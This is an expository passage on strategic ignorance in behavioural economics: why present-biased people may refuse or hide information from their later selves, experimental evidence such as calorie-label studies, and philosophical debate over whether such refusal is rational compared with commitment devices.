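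The reason for the factor of two is easiest to see with one person at two dates. A woman will decide next month how much to spend on a car, and a test drive would show her how much she enjoys driving it. Today she thinks that each extra point of enjoyment, on some scale, justifies spending another a dollars. In the showroom she will spend another b dollars. If the drive raises her estimate by x points, her ideal spending today rises by ax. Without the drive, she would miss that change entirely and be off by ax. With it, she would be off by (b − a)x. Since her loss grows with the square of the error, the drive improves her payoff by an amount proportional to

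a² − (b − a)² = b(2a − b),

which is positive only if b lies between 0 and 2a.

If a is 100 and b is 180, she will overspend by 80 dollars for each point of good news instead of underspending by 100, so she should take the drive. If b is 250, she will overspend by 150, and she should stay away. She can still read about the car's reliability if she expects to react sensibly. Benkert and colleagues note that a researcher who drops one attribute may learn more about the others, and that he stops learning completely only when the disagreement is large on every attribute. Their result assumes the attributes are independent. If fast cars tend to break down, she also learns something about the drive from a reliability report.

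In an extension, Benkert and colleagues let one agent both learn and choose, with tastes that may change in between because of illness, a lost job or poor self-control. A sophisticated agent may then ignore an attribute completely so that its future self can't overreact to it. If the woman thinks her tastes will change only with probability q, the improvement is proportional to a² − q(b − a)², so b has to be larger before she stays away. With q = 1/4, b must be more than three times a. Benkert and colleagues also find that a naive agent can do better than a sophisticated one if we judge both by their later tastes, because the sophisticated agent withholds information its later self would have valued.

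Present bias causes this kind of overreaction when the pleasure is immediate and the loss comes later. Let δ = 1, and suppose that spending d brings pleasure θd at once and a loss of d²/2 later. Self 0 wants to spend θ, but Self 1 spends θ/β, so he reacts to news about θ 1/β times as strongly as Self 0 would like. When β is below 1/2, the reaction is more than twice as strong and Self 0 strictly prefers not to know θ, whereas an exponential discounter always wants to know it.

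The novelist's problem depended heavily on her having only two options. If she can instead choose any level of effort d, with an immediate disutility of d²/2 and a later benefit of θd, Self 0 wants an effort of θ and Self 1 makes an effort of βθ. Self 1 reacts too weakly to news about her ability, but always in the right direction, so the news helps her however low β is. Bad news hurt the novelist because it made her give up entirely, and she would have no reason to refuse it if she could respond by working a little less.

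### Learning something that should not matter

Avoiding a subject helps only if the later self doesn't hear about it from someone else. Kitano and Yanagita (2026) show in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* that a person who fears her later self will hear about a subject that way may want to learn about it, even though she wishes her later self would ignore it.

In their model, a voter will have to approve or reject a candidate. Today she cares only about whether the candidate's policy is good, but she knows that by election day a scandal may sway her. The four kinds of candidate in the table are equally likely, and rejecting any of them is worth 0. (The payoffs are an example that fits the model.)

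| Candidate | Value of approval to today's voter | Value of approval to her later self |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy, no scandal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good policy, scandal | 1 | −1 |
| Bad policy, no scandal | −1 | −0.5 |
| Bad policy, scandal | −1 | −3 |

The obvious plan is for the voter to read about each candidate's policy and mute everything else. If she learns nothing else, she will approve every candidate with a good policy, because such candidates are worth 0.25 on average to her later self. Her present self expects 0.5 from this plan.

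Now suppose her news feed later brings up a vague rumor. It does so for every good-policy candidate who has been in a scandal and for two-thirds of those who haven't. After hearing the rumor, she thinks a scandal is 60% likely, so approval is worth 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 to her, which is low enough for her to reject the candidate. She approves only one candidate in twelve, and today's voter gets 0.083.

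She can protect herself by finding out today whether the candidate has both a good policy and a clean record. If so, no rumor can change her mind, and she will approve. If not, her later self will want to reject the candidate whatever else she hears. Today's voter gets 0.25 for certain. She rejects good candidates who have scandals, but a rumor can no longer lead her to reject those who don't.

Kitano and Yanagita prove that a voter who plans for the worst has to learn about scandals among candidates with good policies if a scandal would outweigh a good policy for her later self. Similarly, she has to learn about an attractive but irrelevant feature among candidates with bad policies if that feature would outweigh a bad policy. If both are true, it is enough for her to learn only about the irrelevant feature, because her later self will ignore the policy.

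The argument relies on her judging each plan by its worst possible outcome. If she went by expected payoff and thought the damaging rumor less than 60% likely, reading only about the policy would be better in this example. Her selves in the model also disagree because their tastes differ, not because of present bias, so the model applies to a present-biased person only if her disagreement with her later self takes a similar form.

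### Hiding news that has already come

The smoker, the car buyer and the voter choose what to learn before they know what they will find out. If they avoid information, they miss any good news as well as any bad. A person who has already heard bad news can try to keep just that news from her later self. Bénabou and Tirole model this as a game between a self who knows the news and a later self who may not remember it.

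Suppose the novelist's friend has promised to call if he dislikes her stories, and won't call otherwise. She thinks there is a 3/4 chance that he will call. The expected benefit of writing the novel is 4 if he calls and 12 if he doesn't. Next year she will find out whether writing it would take an effort of 3 or 7, which are equally likely. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 1.

Self 1 writes if the effort is below 0.6 times the benefit she expects. If she remembers a call, this limit is 2.4, so she never writes. If she is sure there was no call, it is 7.2, so she always writes. If she has no idea whether there was a call, she expects a benefit of 6, so the limit is 3.6 and she writes only if the effort is 3.

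After a call, Self 0 still wants her to write if the effort is 3, because the novel would then be worth 4 − 3 = 1. So she has a reason to make the call harder to remember. Bénabou and Tirole's model requires only that she can make good news easier or harder to recall than bad news, which may itself take some effort. It doesn't assume that people can delete memories at will. She might avoid her friend, throw away her notes, think up reasons why he has poor taste or keep rereading an old compliment.

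Self 1 may not remember a call, but she knows what she is like. Let q be the probability that no call came and λ the probability that she would remember one. If she remembers nothing, then by Bayes' rule the probability that there was no call is

r = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

With q = 1/4, r is 1 if she always remembers bad news, 0.4 if she remembers half of it, and 1/4 if she always forgets it.

If hiding the call takes no effort, her behavior can settle into more than one pattern:

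- If Self 1 thinks that she always remembers bad news, then having no memory of a call makes her fully confident. Hiding a call would lead her to write even if the effort were 7. Self 0 would gain 1 or lose 3 with equal probability, so she doesn't hide it.
- If Self 1 thinks that she always forgets bad news, she expects a benefit of 6 and writes only if the effort is 3. Hiding a call can then gain 1 and can't lose anything, so Self 0 always hides it.

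Both patterns are equilibria, because in each Self 1 is right about her own habits. In a third equilibrium, she hides bad news some of the time. An exponential discounter would gain nothing by hiding the call, since she would write at an effort of 3 even if she remembered it.

Bénabou and Tirole show how the possible equilibria depend on β when the effort can take any value in a range. If the novelist's effort is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, honesty is the only equilibrium when β is above 0.8, and systematic denial is the only one when β is below 0.5. All three patterns are possible in between, so two people with the same bias may treat bad news quite differently. When hiding bad news takes effort, a small change in how hard it is to hide can also move someone from one pattern to another.

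### When denial makes things worse

With the two possible efforts, the novelist expects 1.75 if she is honest with herself and 1.5 if she is in denial. Denial gains her 0.375, because she writes after a call when the effort is low. But it loses her 0.625, because when her friend liked the stories and didn't call, she is no longer confident enough to write when the effort is high. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose entourage doesn't dare bring him bad news, so he can never be sure that things are going well.

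In denial, Self 1 knows exactly as much as if the friend had never read the stories, but she reaches that state differently than in strategic ignorance. If her earlier self had to decide in advance, and was sure to remember the verdict, she would ask for it, because it would be worth 0.25 to her. But on the day of the call, the earlier self considers only the effect of hiding this piece of news. Self 1's general distrust of her memory is already fixed, and being honest once can't reduce it.

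Denial can be better than honesty. If the chance of a low effort were 70% instead of 50%, both patterns would still be possible, but she would expect 2.1 from denial and 1.95 from honesty, because she would seldom need the full confidence that denial destroys. When effort can take any value in a range, Bénabou and Tirole find that always hiding bad news beats always remembering it if the probability density of effort falls quickly enough. The density has to fall by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent for each 1% increase in effort. This threshold is 3.5% for β = 0.6 and lower for someone more biased.

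They summarize this by saying that positive thinking can help when tasks are very difficult and willpower is weak. The example suggests that it helps only when the task is hard enough that a person who remembers bad news would give up, but rarely so hard that only a fully confident person would attempt it. When all efforts are equally likely, denial is always worse than honesty. With β = 0.4 and efforts from 0 to 12, denial reduces the novelist's expected payoff by a quarter, yet it is the only equilibrium. If Self 1 came to trust her memory, Self 0 would take advantage of that trust the next time bad news came.

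When hiding news takes no effort, hiding it only some of the time is never better than honesty. In an equilibrium where she does this, Self 0 must be indifferent between hiding a bad call and remembering it. She therefore gains nothing from hiding it, and she is still harmed by her later selves' distrust.

A person who expects this may try to make bad news harder to forget. Charles Darwin wrote that he made a rule of immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones. The novelist could ask her friend for his opinion in writing and keep a copy.

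This assumes that Self 1 fully allows for her forgetfulness. If she took a blank memory to mean that there had been no bad call, Self 0 could mislead her freely. After a bad call, Self 0 would want her to believe that the benefit was 4/0.6, or about 6.7, because she would then write exactly when the effort was below 4. Bénabou and Tirole argue that nobody is quite so trusting, since a person who keeps forgetting criticism will eventually notice. They report that their main results hold even if people allow for their forgetfulness only partly, as long as the allowance isn't too small.

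Even with full allowance, most people can overrate themselves. If many novelists are in denial, they all expect a benefit of 6, which is 2 too high for three-quarters of them and 6 too low for the rest. Under Bayes' rule these errors must average zero, but optimists can still outnumber pessimists. A survey in which most people overestimate their ability is therefore compatible with the model, but it is just as compatible with people being bad at judging themselves.

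Psychologists have found that people tend to remember their successes better than their failures, and Bénabou and Tirole cite this as evidence for selective memory. People might also remember selectively because they enjoy thinking well of themselves, and the game works in much the same way with that motive. The two explanations make different predictions when ability can replace effort, as it can for a student who only needs to pass. A student who wants to keep herself working should then play down her good grades, whereas one who wants to feel clever should dwell on them.

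## What does the evidence from people show?

People turn down free information for many reasons, so counting refusals can't show how often present bias is the cause. Studying what would lead people to accept the information is more useful.

The smoker sends the nurse away because he expects to smoke if she reassures him. If his host no longer offers cigars, if he has bound himself not to smoke, or if the result will arrive too late to influence him, her test can't harm him. He should then take it for a small reward or out of mild curiosity. A man who refuses the test for this reason should also smoke less than he would if he knew the result. Someone who simply dreads bad news would refuse even if he had no chance to smoke, because the result would still frighten him.

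Refusal should also depend on β. A man without present bias should take the test, and so should one whose bias is so strong that he would smoke if he learned nothing. But a link between refusal and β is weaker evidence than the other signs, because dread of bad news could also produce it. Bad news is unpleasant immediately and useful only later, so present bias makes a person who dreads it more inclined to refuse.

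### Not knowing as an excuse

For *Strategic self-ignorance*, Thunström and colleagues invited 148 people in Stockholm to what they described as a lunchtime survey. Each person chose between a chicken dish and a beef dish, knowing that one contained 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. The experimenters then told the 55 people in a control group that the chicken dish had 900 calories. The other 93 could pick up either a sheet with this information or a blank one, and 54 of them (58%) took the blank one. Everyone could switch dishes before eating, and the experimenters weighed the leftovers.

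The table shows what happened among the people who had first chosen the chicken. They had the most reason to change their minds.

| Group | People | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, told the calories | 36 | 558 |
| Free to choose whether to know | 56 | 676 |
| Those among the 56 who took the information | 27 | 546 |
| Those among the 56 who declined it | 29 | 798 |

The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable, because those diners didn't choose which group to be in. The diners in the last two rows chose whether to get the information, and those who declined it may just have been hungrier. But if the 27 who accepted it ate as much as similar people in the control group, the 29 who declined would have eaten about 230 fewer calories if they had been told.

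Thunström and colleagues explain this with guilt. In their model, a diner feels guilty if she eats more than an unbiased person would, and she feels less guilty if she doesn't know that the meal is fattening. She is also naive, and thinks of each large lunch as an exception. An unbiased diner (β = 1) would eat the right amount and feel no guilt, so she would take the information.

Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker also stays ignorant and is also present-biased, but his ignorance has the opposite effect on his behavior.

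| | Ignorance as restraint (the smoker) | Ignorance as excuse (the diner) |
|---|---|---|
| Who avoids the information | A self that worries about a later self's choice | The self that is about to indulge |
| Effect of not knowing | Less indulgence | More indulgence |
| Foresight of one's own bias | Necessary, at least in part | Unnecessary |
| Attitude to a device that enforces moderation | Welcomes it | Would rather not use it now |
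| Effect of making the person look | Indulges more | Indulges less |

The 58% figure is therefore not evidence for the restraint theory, although both kinds of behavior are called strategic ignorance. Thunström and colleagues note that their findings are very different from what Carrillo and Mariotti's model implies. Finding that people with a lower β refused more often wouldn't favor either account, because it would be consistent with both.

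### What the diners believed

The same team repeated the experiment in Copenhagen with 201 people. This time the beef dish had more calories (890 against 500), and desk dividers hid people's choices from one another. Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020) report in *Strategic ignorance of health risk* that 44 of the 96 people offered the calorie information (46%) declined it. They also added a group that could not find out the calories.

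Among people who had first chosen the beef, those who had to hear the calorie count ate 458 calories on average. Those who could choose whether to know ate 585, and those who had no chance to find out ate 608. Offering people the information without requiring them to hear it therefore made little difference, and the gap between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

These figures also show why the calorie experiments are a poor test of whether people avoid information to restrain their future selves. The theory applies to people who already behave as their earlier selves want when they lack the information, like the smoker who is worried enough to abstain. The beef eaters in Copenhagen ate most when they lacked it, so an earlier self who wanted them to eat less should have asked for it.

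Nordström and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 theory of optimal expectations. In this theory, a person partly chooses what to believe. If she persuades herself that her lunch is probably the lighter one, she worries less while she eats, though she also eats more, which may harm her later. Once she has read the label, she can no longer persuade herself. She could avoid the label for this reason without being present-biased, but present bias would make her more likely to, because she would care less about the later harm.

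To test the theory, the experimenters asked people after lunch how many calories their meal had contained. Those who had declined to find out guessed 550 on average, while those who never had the chance guessed 650. Nordström and colleagues argue that theories based on guilt, dread or self-image can't explain this gap, because those theories take people's beliefs about the risk as given.

The gap suggests wishful thinking, but the beliefs might have come before the refusal. A woman who was already fairly sure she had picked the lighter meal had little to gain from opening the envelope. Some people also gave figures other than 500 or 890, so they had apparently forgotten the two numbers or never taken them in.

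### Does measured present bias predict refusal?

Thunström and colleagues estimated β with two hypothetical questions about money. They asked people how much they would have to receive in two months to give up 5,000 kronor today, and how much they would have to receive in three months to give up 5,000 kronor in one month. Both choices involve a two-month wait, so δ cancels out and β is the second answer divided by the first. Someone who answers 5,500 kronor to the first question and 5,225 to the second has a β of 0.95.

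The average β was 1.005, which means no present bias. Under the guilt model, a person without present bias should take the information, yet most people in the experiment declined it. Either the questions failed to detect a bias that people have about food, or many of the 54 had another reason for picking the blank sheet.

The questions could also measure only a mild bias. The later amounts ran from 5,010 to 5,905 kronor, so the lowest β the questions could measure was about 0.85. The novelist in the earlier example refused her friend's verdict only if her β was between 0.2 and 0.5, which is too low for these questions to measure.

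In the full sample, people with a lower β were slightly less likely to refuse, the opposite of what the guilt model predicts, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The predicted relationship appears only after the researchers drop five people with extreme values. A fall of 0.01 in β then makes a person about 8 percentage points more likely to refuse, which seems implausibly large. At that rate, a difference of 0.05, the amount by which our imaginary respondent falls short of 1, would raise the chance of refusal by about 40 points. The estimate comes from 74 people and a calculation that also includes eleven other characteristics, such as age, smoking and education.

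In Copenhagen, Nordström and colleagues had people choose among real payments and fill in a questionnaire about self-control. Neither measure reliably predicted who would refuse information. The estimates changed so much with the details of the calculation that the researchers saw no point in reporting them. But they had set the earliest payment a week away so that all the payments would be equally easy to collect. Present bias (β) can't be measured from choices among future payments, so the experiment tells us little about whether it matters.

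Other studies have linked information avoidance to self-control, although not to β itself. Nordström and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Woolley and Risen in which 63% of people who imagined being in a restaurant chose not to learn how many calories a dessert had. When the researchers told them anyway, these people were more likely to order the dessert than those who had asked to know. In a 2019 study by Thunström, people with poor self-control over food reacted more negatively to calorie information and were willing to pay less for a hypothetical meal that came with it. These results fit the excuse account better than the restraint account, because the people who avoided information seem to have wanted to indulge.

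Choices about money may also be a poor guide to choices about other things. Cheung (2020) measured present bias for food and for money in the same people. On average, they chose to receive 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the earlier date when that date was today than when it was in the future. The two biases were only moderately correlated, which might explain the weak results in Stockholm. But the money measure predicted people's weight, drinking and smoking better than the food measure did, so it evidently captures something about behavior outside the laboratory.

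Certainty matters too. *Temptation* (2024) describes a 1995 experiment in which Keren and Roelofsma offered hypothetical choices between 50 dollars and 55 dollars four weeks later.

| | Chose $50 now over $55 in 4 weeks | Chose $50 in 26 weeks over $55 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment certain | 82% | 37% |
| Payment has a 50% chance | 39% | 33% |

The difference between the two columns, which measures present bias, is 45 points when the payment is certain and only 6 when it is not. Questions about imaginary money, or about payments that people will probably never receive, may therefore underestimate the bias. *Temptation* gives the example of a study that paid out on only three of 3,757 decisions. The argument for ignorance may also be weaker if the immediate payoff is a gamble, unlike the smoker's pleasure or the novelist's effort, which are certain.

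A related prediction also lacks support. Present-biased people should explore too little, because trying something unfamiliar often means giving up a reliable reward now for knowledge that will be useful later. Three experiments in *Does a bias toward the present influence exploratory choice?* found no sign of this, but the researchers concluded that their materials might not have triggered present bias.

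### Avoiding news that nobody can use

In their 2017 survey *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein distinguish between avoiding information because of how it feels to know and avoiding it because of what people will do once they know. The restraint theory is about the second kind of avoidance. Mariotti and colleagues similarly separate their own model, which is about self-control, from work on the pleasure and pain of looking ahead.

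Some of the best evidence that people avoid information because of their feelings comes from Huntington's disease. This inherited disease damages the nervous system and has no cure, and a genetic test can show whether someone will develop it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found in 2013 that people at risk tend to avoid the test. Nordström and colleagues cite their study because it also found that untested people underestimate their risk. Dread and wishful thinking explain this optimism. A person might also refuse the test for the same reason as the runner, who fears that bad news would destroy her resolve to look after herself, but that wouldn't explain the optimism, because the runner judges her risk correctly.

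Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) let people pay to avoid a test for either of two types of herpes virus. About three times as many people avoided the test for the type people fear more as avoided the other. Present bias alone does not obviously explain this difference, unless the two results would affect people's later choices differently.

*Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) comes closer to the case in which a later self can't act on the news. Participants in the United States could take a $4 bonus, knowing that for a minority of them this would reduce a charity donation by $15. Nine out of ten took it. They then learned that in a second session a day or two later, when nothing could change the outcome, they could open a virtual envelope and find out whether their choice had reduced the donation.

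Each participant ranked three arrangements: opening the envelope automatically, deciding next time, and never receiving an offer to open it. Participants had to repeat a short, dull task to confirm that they preferred one arrangement to another. Of the 662 people in the analysis, 49% ranked "never receiving an offer" above both alternatives.

About two-thirds preferred not seeing the news to seeing it, but this is weaker evidence of dread because opening the envelope would cost them between 25 cents and a dollar. Anyone who didn't care about the news would also prefer to leave it closed. The fee can't explain the 49%, since a person who only wanted to save money could turn down the offer when it came. But fewer than half of this group would give up any money to make sure they didn't receive the offer.

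Since the news was useless, fear of what a later self would do with it can't explain why so many people wanted to avoid it. Many wrote that they wanted to stop thinking about their choice or keep hoping it had done no harm. The experiment doesn't refute the restraint theory, because people may avoid useful and useless news for different reasons.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether people can rely on their later selves not to look. Half the participants received the offer regardless of what they had asked for. Of the 134 in this half who had wanted no offer, only 4 opened the envelope. Those who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer generally took longer to turn it down, which suggests that resisting was unpleasant even when they succeeded. If the smoker's later selves were this dependable, he could be fairly sure of staying ignorant. They may be less dependable, because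 they would have to hold out for years instead of a day or two, and they could take the test for free.

*Temptation and self-control in intrinsic preferences for information* (2023), the public registration of this trial, lists a planned comparison by time preference and impulse control. Roy-Chowdhury asked participants to rate their patience and self-control from 0 to 10. Neither rating was a good predictor of who would avoid the news. This would be expected if participants were avoiding guilt, but a self-rating isn't a measure of β, and participants gave theirs after making their choices.

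### Self-image and inattention

People also use ignorance to protect their opinion of themselves, even when no later self is involved. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes a 2007 experiment by Dana and colleagues in which one person decided how to divide money with a stranger. When the deciders knew how each option would affect the stranger, 74% chose the fairer one, but when they could avoid finding out, only 47% both found out and chose fairly. A selfish choice damages a person's self-image less if she can say she didn't know it would hurt anybody.

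The same wish to think well of oneself could explain why somebody avoids a test of her ability, and also the results from Stockholm and Copenhagen, if people like to think of themselves as healthy eaters. Researchers could distinguish this motive from the restraint theory by fixing a person's later choices before she decides whether to learn how able she is. She would then have no reason to refuse if she only wanted to protect her motivation, but she would still have one if she wanted to keep thinking well of herself.

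Outside the laboratory, many people who seem to be avoiding information may not have noticed it. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein count someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would decline it even if it were free. Many restaurant customers don't meet the first condition for calorie labels. Nordström and colleagues cite a survey which found that only 54% of customers had noticed calorie information four weeks after New York City required fast-food restaurants to display it. In King County, Washington, 18 months after a similar rule, 62% of customers at food chains and 30% at coffee chains said they had seen the figures.

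Some of the others may have looked away on purpose, but there is evidence that inattention matters. Another study that Nordström and colleagues cite found that people respond more to calorie figures on the left of a menu item than on the right. The position of a number should make little difference to someone determined not to know it. The experiments in Stockholm and Copenhagen largely avoid this problem, because each person had to pick one of two sheets or envelopes and knew which contained the information.

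### Ignorance that keeps people working

The experiment that looks most like the novelist's case is in *More effort with less pay* (Huck, Szech and Wenner, 2025), where people did a tedious task for a piece rate that was either low or ten times higher. Workers who learned their rate adjusted their effort to it. When workers could choose whether to learn it, about a third preferred not to, and these workers did very well. Workers also did well when the experimenters kept the rate from them, so the result isn't just due to hard-working people choosing ignorance.

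Someone who feared losing motivation might well refuse to learn her rate. Learning that it was low would discourage her, whereas if she didn't know, she would work as if it were somewhere between low and high. But this explains only part of the result, because the uninformed workers tended to outperform everyone else, even those who knew their rate was high. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an uninformed worker responds to the average of the two rates, so she should do no more than someone who is certain of the high one. Huck and colleagues again favor optimal expectations as the explanation, and they don't use present bias.

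Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's slider experiment shows that bad news about ability can reduce effort, but their subjects couldn't refuse the news. Huck and colleagues let people refuse information and found that ignorance increased effort, but present bias isn't needed to explain their results. Each experiment supports one step of the argument, but neither shows that people refuse information because they expect their later selves to give up too soon.

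### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested the restraint theory directly. A direct test would measure present bias properly, offer useful information in advance, and vary whether the later self is free to act on it.

Such an experiment could use a dull task that people do next week for a reward they receive a month later. The researchers would first estimate each person's β from choices about real work, some of it due immediately. They would also ask her to predict her later choices, to see how far she foresees her bias. They would need another group that learns nothing about the reward, to find out who does the task without that information.

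They would then offer everyone else a free report on how large the reward will be, with a small payment for reading it so that nobody refuses out of indifference. They would randomly assign these people to three groups. The first could skip the task next week. The second could sign a binding promise to do it if the reward is above a level they choose today. The third would have to do it whatever the reward. If people refuse the report to keep themselves from skipping the task, refusals should be common only in the first group, and mainly among those who foresee their own present bias and would do the task without the report. If they refuse because they dread learning that the reward is small, refusals should be about as common in the third group as in the first.

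## Is refusing the information rational, and would binding oneself be better?

An experiment could show that people refuse information to restrain their later selves, but not whether they are right to do so. Consider the novelist with β = 0.4, who expects 4 if she stays ignorant and 3.9375 if she hears her friend's verdict. Her case for refusing has four premises:

1. Her preferences today are coherent, and there is nothing wrong with having them.
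2. She correctly foresees what Self 1 would do with the verdict and without it.
3. She can't decide now what Self 1 will do. She can only affect what Self 1 knows.
4. A rational person chooses whichever available option does best by her present preferences.

If all four are true, she should refuse the information. He and Zhou similarly conclude that, for sophisticated agents in general, following an intrapersonal equilibrium becomes a rational choice when a commitment device is unavailable or wouldn't help.

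### Testing the premises

Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a pleasure merely because it is further in the future. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds that their main arguments assume a preference needs a reason, which followers of David Hume deny. Humeans can criticize preferences for contradicting one another, but not merely for being odd.

The novelist's refusal is defensible even if present bias is irrational. At date 0 she ranks novels as an exponential discounter would, and only Self 1 gives the present extra weight. Self 0 is sensibly guarding against a foolish choice she might make later, like someone who hands over her car keys before a party.

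Self 1 has a possible defense too. Derek Parfit and others have argued that we may care less about a future self who shares fewer of our memories and values. Podgorski replies with the case of Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and a pill that will change his memory and personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it under the pill's influence. If a weaker psychological connection justified discounting, Jekyll could reasonably choose the two-hour operation, but Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the one-hour operation. The defense also fits the (β, δ) model badly, because in that model a person's concern drops sharply between today and tomorrow, although her memories and values hardly change overnight.

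The second premise can fail in either direction. A naive novelist accepts a verdict that harms her, but one who overestimates her bias may refuse a verdict that would help. If her β is 0.7 and she believes it is 0.4, she turns down information worth 0.04 to her. Overestimating can still be the safer mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when an agent minimizing costs over many steps overestimates its bias as b′, it never incurs more than b′ times the lowest possible cost. An agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one.

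The third premise depends on which commitment devices she has. A well-known objection to the fourth is that a person who always follows her present preferences may pay and get nothing in return.

### The money pump

Suppose that on Monday the man who weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t) owns a claim to a reward of 16 on Tuesday.

- On Monday, a trader offers to exchange this claim for 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The man values his claim at 8 and the new one at 10, so he pays.
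- On Tuesday, the trader offers him 16 immediately in exchange for the 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 0.5. Keeping the 30 is worth 15 to him and the exchange is worth 15.5, so he pays again.

He ends up with the 16 he had at the start, minus two fees. Both selves would have preferred him to refuse both offers. An exponential discounter who accepted the first offer would refuse the second.

Podgorski presents a money pump of this kind and several replies. Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden object that no self ever controls both trades. The Monday self would accept the first and block the second if he could, and each self takes the better of the two options he has. Hedden also argues that standards of rationality apply only to a person at a single time, because her past and future thoughts lie outside her present perspective, just as other people's do.

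This reply doesn't excuse someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, even though any series of trades takes time. Her preferences are inconsistent at a single moment, so we can criticize her without mentioning any trades. The man's preferences on Monday are consistent, and so are his preferences on Tuesday.

The pump also works only if the man discounts on Tuesday the same way he did on Monday. If he had become more patient and valued a payoff one day away at 2/3 of its amount, the 30 would be worth 20 to him and he would keep it. Arif Ahmed argues that a rational person can't change like this, because how long she has already lived has no bearing on how much she should care about her future. Podgorski answers that a change may be rationally permissible even without a reason for it. People's tastes change in other ways, for example when they have children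 and care less about their careers. They too could lose money by trading back and forth, but we don't usually call them irrational.

Foresight also offers some protection. If the man knows that the trader will return on Tuesday, he refuses the first offer, because he would be paying only to get his 16 back. But the trader can still make money from him. Suppose the man starts with the claim to 30 on Wednesday. The prospect of Tuesday's offer reduces its value to him on Monday from 10 to 7.75, so he would pay up to 2.25 for the trader to stay away. The novelist spoils her competition entry to get similar protection, which an exponential discounter wouldn't need.

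### Whose preferences should count?

Each self can act rationally and still leave the person worse off overall. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an agent can do a task today at a cost of 1 or tomorrow at a cost of just under b. The agent understands its bias perfectly, but it still waits and incurs almost b times the necessary cost. To call this a mistake, we need a standard of what is good for the agent as a whole.

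*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) objects that using only the preferences of the self that makes the plan makes her a dictator over all the others, like a generation that forces its descendants to carry out its wishes. The novelist's Self 1 could make this complaint because she would rather hear the verdict. Before she knows θ, she expects 1.125 if she is going to hear it and 1 if she isn't.

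O'Donoghue and Rabin used another standard, long-run utility, which drops β and discounts all payoffs by δ alone. It agrees with Self 0 in the novelist's case, because β multiplies everything she is comparing. The two can disagree when some of the payoffs are immediate. For example, the woman who expects a little news about her repayments buys a boat now to keep her later self from making a worse purchase. In long-run utility, buying now is worth −11 and waiting is worth −4.5, so buying now is a mistake even though it is her best reply to her later self. Ignoring the news, if she could, would give her 0 by either standard.

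*Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates the utility that guides a person's behavior from the utility by which we judge her welfare. This separation allows us to take the long-run view as the standard and treat choices dominated by short-run desires as mistakes. But a person's behavior can't show which standard to use. If Self 1 gives up the novel, we could say either that she made a mistake or that Self 0 asked too much of her.

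The most cautious standard is the Pareto criterion, under which one arrangement is better than another only if at least one self prefers it and none prefers the other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that this leaves some outcomes unranked. The novelist's choice about whether to hear the verdict is one such case, because Self 0 prefers ignorance and Self 1 prefers information. The criterion does rank ignorance above complete learning for the man who can smoke every evening, since all his selves do better that way. The same paper also criticizes long-run utility, proving that it violates the paper's own Pareto condition even when β = 1, where long-run utility is the same as the first self's utility and the selves no longer conflict.

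He and Zhou conclude that ranking naive, committed and sophisticated agents may not be meaningful, because there is no uniform criterion for comparing them. The novelist's refusal is easier to defend than the boat purchase, since both Self 0 and the long-run view support the refusal. But by either standard, she could imagine a better arrangement than ignorance.

### Ignorance compared with a binding rule

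Self 1 keeps working because she lacks the information that could make her give up. Suppose the novelist could instead sign a contract to write the book if her friend reports that θ is above 0.1, and to drop it otherwise. The table shows Self 0's payoffs divided by β, as before, and the payoffs Self 1 expects at date 1, before she knows θ.

| Arrangement | When she writes if β = 0.4 | Self 0's payoff | Self 1's payoff | Payoff to an exponential discounter |
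|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information without a rule | θ above 0.25 | 3.9375 | 1.125 | 4.05 |
| Ignorance | always | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Information with a binding rule | θ above 0.1 | 4.05 | 1.08 | 4.05 |

With the contract, Self 0 gets as much as an exponential discounter gets from the information alone. Ignorance gives her less because she also writes the one novel in ten that even Self 0 would want her to drop. Ignorance therefore substitutes for commitment but deprives her of useful information.

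Self 1 also prefers the contract to ignorance, because she doesn't want to write the hopeless novels either. A self at date 2 might disagree if she no longer cared about past effort, because she would then want every novel written. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that applying the Pareto criterion requires assumptions about how people rank what has already happened.

If Self 0 can stay ignorant, the contract would add only 0.05 to her later payoff, which is worth 0.02 to her today. If her friend is going to tell her the verdict anyway, the contract would add 0.1125, worth 0.045 today. Turning down the verdict takes no effort, so she will choose ignorance if the effort of arranging the contract is greater than 0.02.

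She might also be unable to get a contract like this. Somebody would have to know θ, check whether she was writing and punish her if she wasn't. A simpler promise to write regardless of θ would give her 4, the same as ignorance.

A contract may also be too rigid. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she will be ill next year, which would raise the effort from 1 to 8, and the contract makes no exception for illness. She then expects about 2.8 with the contract, or only 2.9 with the best possible cutoff for θ. Ignorance gives her 3.2, because she will still know whether she is ill and will write only if she is healthy. Information without a contract gives her 3.15. Ignorance is better than either alternative here because it stops Self 1 from responding to θ but leaves her free to respond to everything else.

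Some commitment devices are more flexible. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack describe a sophisticated agent who prefers to be taxed. She has β = 1/8 and δ = 1, and three chances to do something pleasant once, such as using a ticket that is valid on any one of three evenings. Each evening there is a 3/4 chance of a good show, worth 1.5 to her, and a 1/4 chance of a poor one, worth 0.25. She learns which it is before deciding whether to go.

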